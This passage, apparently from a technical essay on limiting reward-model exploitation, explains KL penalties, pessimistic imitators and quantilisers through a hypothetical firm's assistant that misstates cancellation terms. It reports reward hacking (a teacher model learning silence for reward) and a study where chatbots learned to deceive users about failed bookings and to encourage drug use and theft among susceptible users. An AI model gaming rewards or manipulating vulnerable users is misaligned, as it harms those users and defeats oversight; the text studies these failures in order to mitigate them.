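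Suppose the firm launches a family plan, and its logs contain no cancellations of such plans. The imitator gives 2% weight to the hypothesis that staff misstate the terms to every family-plan customer, and 98% to the hypothesis that they do so 1% of the time. Suppose also that a single assistant handles these customers one after another, with its earlier replies still in context. The first misstatement adds 3.5 nats to the assistant's divergence from the imitator. It is also evidence for the hypothesis that staff always misstate the terms, so the second misstatement adds only 0.4 nats and later ones almost nothing. A hundred misstatements in a row add 3.9 nats in total. With an imitator that always gave misstatements a probability of 1%, each would add 4.6 nats, for a total of 460.

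The hypothetical firm's assistant starts each conversation with no history, so it would incur the initial penalty every time. The argument applies mainly to long conversations and to systems that carry a long history from one task to the next.

The formal version uses an idealised imitator that considers every hypothesis a computer program can express, and gives each a prior weight of 2^(−L), where L is the length of its program in bits. This scheme is called Solomonoff induction. Let E be an event that has just happened for the first time. For any target below the highest reward that the imitator's own model of the world allows, Cohen and colleagues prove that some policy exceeds the target with a total divergence from the imitator of at most about

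K(U) + K(E) + K(s) + d bits

K(x) is the length of the shortest program for x, U is the reward function, s is the target multiplied by the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far, and d is a small constant. A bit is 0.69 nats.

The proof pairs each hypothesis about the trusted people with a second one that agrees with it until E happens and then follows a policy that beats the target. Since E had never happened before, the data can't distinguish the two. The second program is longer only by Δ, the number of bits in the formula, so it keeps at least 2^(−Δ) of the first one's weight. Once E happens, the imitator therefore gives the high-reward policy a total weight of at least 2^(−Δ), and following that policy adds at most Δ bits of divergence from the imitator, however long it continues.

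The amount of training data doesn't appear in the bound. As data accumulates, the simplest event that has never happened becomes more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, and although the theorem proves that a bad policy exists near the imitator, training won't necessarily find it. The bound is also tight only when the reward has a short description, such as "add up the recorded rewards". A program that contains a reward model with billions of parameters has no short description.

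Changing the distance measure doesn't remove the difficulty. A chi-squared penalty would penalise the first unfamiliar step more heavily, but it would still measure distance from the same uncertain imitator. Cohen and colleagues show that limiting the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes, is worse than limiting KL. A limit of 0.01 would let the firm's assistant misstate the terms in 1% of replies even if the reference were perfect and never did so. A KL limit would rule that assistant out, because its KL divergence from the reference would be infinite.

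### A teacher that stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on a language model, Mixtral-8x7B. The model played a student in a written conversation and was also the reference for a second policy, which played the teacher. A separate classifier scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, and that score was the teacher's reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

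The researchers found a fixed KL penalty hard to tune. It either had no effect once the teacher found a profitable strategy or stopped the teacher from learning anything. They therefore built the limit into the policy itself, which could diverge from its reference by at most 10 or 20 nats in total per conversation.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student often responded with an empty reply, which the classifier scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more exchanges and so more rewards. With 10 nats, the budget was too small for the change of spacing, and the teacher produced empty replies less reliably. In both cases, it used most of its budget on the first few replies. After that, continued silence was likely under the reference model too, so each further empty reply used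 little of the budget.

GPT-3.5, another language model, compared the teachers' conversations. It preferred the untrained reference's teaching to the 20-nat policy's 89% of the time, and to the 10-nat policy's 85% of the time. Longer conversations with the same total budget had a lower average divergence per token, but empty replies were about as frequent as in shorter conversations with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. A low divergence per token can therefore be misleading, and engineers should look at the total over a conversation.

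A budget of 10 nats would let a policy always do something that the language model does in one conversation out of 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence, so they infer that the policy was further from real people than from the model. This inference depends on a judgement about the training text, which may contain blank templates and badly formatted transcripts. The experiment is stronger evidence that a policy can use part of its budget to switch a language model to a simple pattern, then continue the pattern using little more. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't confirm that high-reward policies tend to be simple, because silence would have been simple under any reward.

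### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy is a *pessimistic* imitator, which lowers the reference's probabilities, whereas a pessimistic reward model lowers the scores. The imitator keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses about how the trusted people act and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help.

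Suppose there are two plausible hypotheses about how the staff treat family-plan customers. In the first, they refund 80% and explain the terms to 20%. In the second, they refund 30% and explain the terms to 70%. The pessimistic imitator refunds with probability 0.3, explains with probability 0.2 and asks for help with probability 0.5.

If the set contains the correct hypothesis, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the staff do. Every log ratio in the policy's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as the matching ratio for the staff, so

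KL(policy‖imitator) ≥ KL(policy‖staff)

Limiting a policy's divergence from the imitator now also limits its divergence from the staff. If staff never do something, a policy with a finite divergence from the imitator can't do it either. Cohen and colleagues cite an earlier theorem showing that a large enough set of hypotheses will, with high probability, contain the correct one at all times, provided it was among the imitator's initial hypotheses.

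People have to be available to answer questions, perhaps for a long time. The theory guarantees that the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, over all time, is finite. This allows the probability to fall almost as slowly as one over the cube root of the number of decisions, which would still be about 1% after a million decisions. The method also discards good actions if the staff would never take them under even one plausible hypothesis.

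The more basic problem is that nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because the models might all overlook the same possibility. The stakes are lower for a subscription firm, which could train several clones and hand a conversation to a person whenever the clones disagree strongly.

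### Harm concentrated in a few conversations

A KL penalty depends only on the average divergence, which can be low even when the policy behaves terribly in a few conversations, as in the example of the annual contracts. Suppose the assistant always misstates the terms in 1% of conversations and copies the clone in the rest. If the clone gives misstatements a probability of 0.001, the divergence in the affected conversations is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. The average over all conversations is 0.069 nats, less than half the divergence of the policy trained at β = 0.2, which served customers better than the staff did.

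The penalty alone does not favour this pattern, because spreading the same number of misstatements evenly over all conversations would give a divergence of only 0.016 nats. Training concentrates them when they raise the reward more with some customers than with others. Suppose some customers are determined to leave, so that any honest reply keeps only 5% of them, while a misstatement keeps 95%. The best policy then gives misstatements to 8.3% of these customers at β = 0.2 and to 89% at β = 0.1, compared with 1.0% and 7.9% of ordinary customers.

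When training weighs reward against a penalty, it makes no difference how few such customers there are, because their share of conversations multiplies both the reward the policy gains from them and the penalty it incurs. With a fixed budget for the average divergence, a small group is easier to exploit. A budget of 0.1 nats would be enough for the policy to deceive every member of a group that makes up 1.4% of customers.

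Limiting the divergence in each kind of conversation would close this gap. With a limit of 0.1 nats, the assistant could misstate the terms to at most 3.7% of any group. Cohen and colleagues define their KL limit similarly, using the worst case over everything the policy might observe.

### Chatbots that learned whom to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) show in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training can produce this kind of selective harm. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model that its developer had already trained for safety, and trained it further on ratings from simulated users. These users were played by other language models, which rated replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.

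The experiments used four settings. In one, users discussed problems such as gambling or drug use with a therapy chatbot. In another, a booking assistant used a tool that always failed, and users could not see the failure. In the third, users asked whether to try something risky, and in the fourth they raised political questions. The experimenters generated about 130,000 opening situations and never used the same one twice in a run.

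When every user could be won over by harmful replies, the model learned to give them within a few rounds. The therapy chatbot encouraged drug use and theft, and the booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful.

The experimenters then made only some of the therapy users susceptible. Notes in the prompt described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and their simulated ratings favoured replies that endorsed what they wanted to do. The notes described the other users as independent, and their ratings favoured replies that discouraged what they wanted to do. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating nearly everyone else properly. The rate of harm among susceptible users was almost the same whatever their share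 of the population.

A forum post summarising *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* suggests that the number of susceptible users in the data matters more than their share. This fits the calculation above, in which the share cancels out. A small group still has to supply enough examples for the model to learn to recognise it, but a product with millions of users would easily provide them.

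Removing the notes about users' characters did not solve the problem. In one variant, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only from what they wrote next. It made more mistakes, but 75% of its conversations with susceptible users were harmful, compared with 20% of those with the others. In another, the notes differed only in that susceptible users liked red and the rest liked blue. The model learned to target the first group faster than when the notes described them as gullible, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. These tests don't show how well the model would find a small susceptible group without the notes, because half of the users were susceptible.

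### Mitigations, and the role of the reference

As the first of two kinds of remedy, Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total. This barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on tests for flattery and toxic language. Even without the extra data, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same on those tests as the original model. General tests rarely include the cues that set off the harmful replies, so a firm would need to test on conversations like those used in training.

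They also used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. They tried several versions of the filter, including one with a long list of principles, one with a five-point scale and one that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

The filter failed for different reasons in different settings. In the therapy setting, it caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned from borderline ones that slightly worse advice earned higher ratings, and extended this to extreme cases. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to travel in bad weather. The filter mostly missed this, even though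 its instructions included the fact that users could not see the tool's errors.

The training held the model to a reference to some degree. It used Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), a relative of direct preference optimization that learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs. KTO's loss depends on the log ratio between the policy and a reference, and the experiments set its β to 0.1. The published pseudocode doesn't specify whether the reference was the original model or the policy from the previous round. If it was the previous round's policy, the reference was reset each round, and each reset would have loosened the tie to the original model.

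Neither remedy changed β, so the study doesn't show whether a larger β would have prevented the manipulation. It does show that a safe reference and a moderate β were not enough to prevent it. The average KL might not have revealed much. If the harmful replies were 50 nats from the reference and went to only 2% of users, they would add just 1 nat to the average.

The users were also simulated, and the experimenters instructed the susceptible ones to favour endorsement. Real people's ratings may be less consistent. Williams and colleagues reply that only a small fraction of real users need to respond in this way. The love-reaction study supports them with a milder case, in which training on real users' heart reactions led a chatbot to say affectionate goodbyes at the wrong moments. It is still unknown how often real feedback would reward serious manipulation.

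### Quantilisers

An older proposal limits how much more probable any action can become than under the reference policy. *New paper* (2015), a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attributes it to Jessica Taylor, a researcher there. She was concerned about systems that maximise an incomplete goal, such as making money on the stock market without regard to whether this causes a crash. Her proposed system, a *quantiliser*, ranks the reference policy's actions by proxy reward and samples at random from the best fraction q of them.

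With q = 0.1, the quantiliser draws from the best tenth of what the reference would do, in the reference's own proportions. Each of those actions becomes ten times as probable, and all others get zero probability. For every action a,

π(a) ≤ π_ref(a) / q

Let c(a) be the harm that an action does, where c is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected harm under π ≤ (expected harm under π_ref) / q

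At q = 0.1, the expected harm is therefore at most ten times the reference's, whatever the proxy rewards are. The divergence is at most ln(1/q), or 2.3 nats.

In the cancellation example, misstatements are 0.1% of the staff's replies and rank highest, followed by discounts. The top tenth of replies therefore contains all the misstatements, and the rest of it is discounts.

| Fraction q | Misstatements | Discounts | Proxy reward | True value |
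|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (staff) | 0.1% | 30% | 0.451 | 0.449 |
| 0.3 | 0.33% | 99.7% | 0.601 | 0.595 |
| 0.1 | 1.0% | 99% | 0.604 | 0.584 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 90% | 0.635 | 0.440 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0% | 0.950 | −1 |

At q = 0.1, the policy is 1.2 nats from the staff, about as far as the best-of-16 policy. Both do much better than a KL-penalised policy at the same distance because they use the proxy only to rank replies, so it makes no difference how far one reply outscores another.

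For the same reason, even an enormous proxy reward can't make a reply more than ten times as common as it is under the clone. But if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, a quantiliser with a very small q mostly selects errors, and Kwa and colleagues' result on thresholds implies that the gain in true value disappears. Targeting is also limited, because the bound holds separately in each conversation. The assistant could misstate the terms to at most 1% of the customers who are determined to leave, compared with 89% under a KL penalty with β = 0.1. An uncertain clone remains a problem, since the quantiliser can still make any strange behaviour the clone allows up to ten times as common.

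The guarantee limits harm only relative to the harm the reference already does. If staff cause a serious complaint in one conversation out of 10,000, a tenfold increase may be tolerable, but if they cause one in 50, it probably isn't. The limit also applies to excellent replies. If staff offer to pause the subscription in one conversation out of 1,000, the policy can offer it in at most one out of 100. The staff's discounts are both fairly common and much better than the average action. *When to use quantilization*, a forum post, concludes that the method is best when such actions exist, and that plain imitation is often better otherwise.

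Harm is harder to limit in longer tasks. If the assistant quantilises each of ten successive replies at q = 0.1, a harmful sequence of replies can become up to ten billion times as probable. Quantilising the whole conversation once keeps the factor at ten, but the firm would then have to generate and rank about ten complete conversations for each real one, which requires a good simulation of the customer.

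Some harms also depend on the total across many conversations. Suppose a regulator fines any firm that gives false terms to more than 0.5% of its customers in a year. A large firm whose staff give false terms to 0.1% of customers would almost never pay the fine. With a quantiliser at q = 0.1, that share would rise to 1% and the firm would almost certainly pay it, even though the guarantee held in every conversation.
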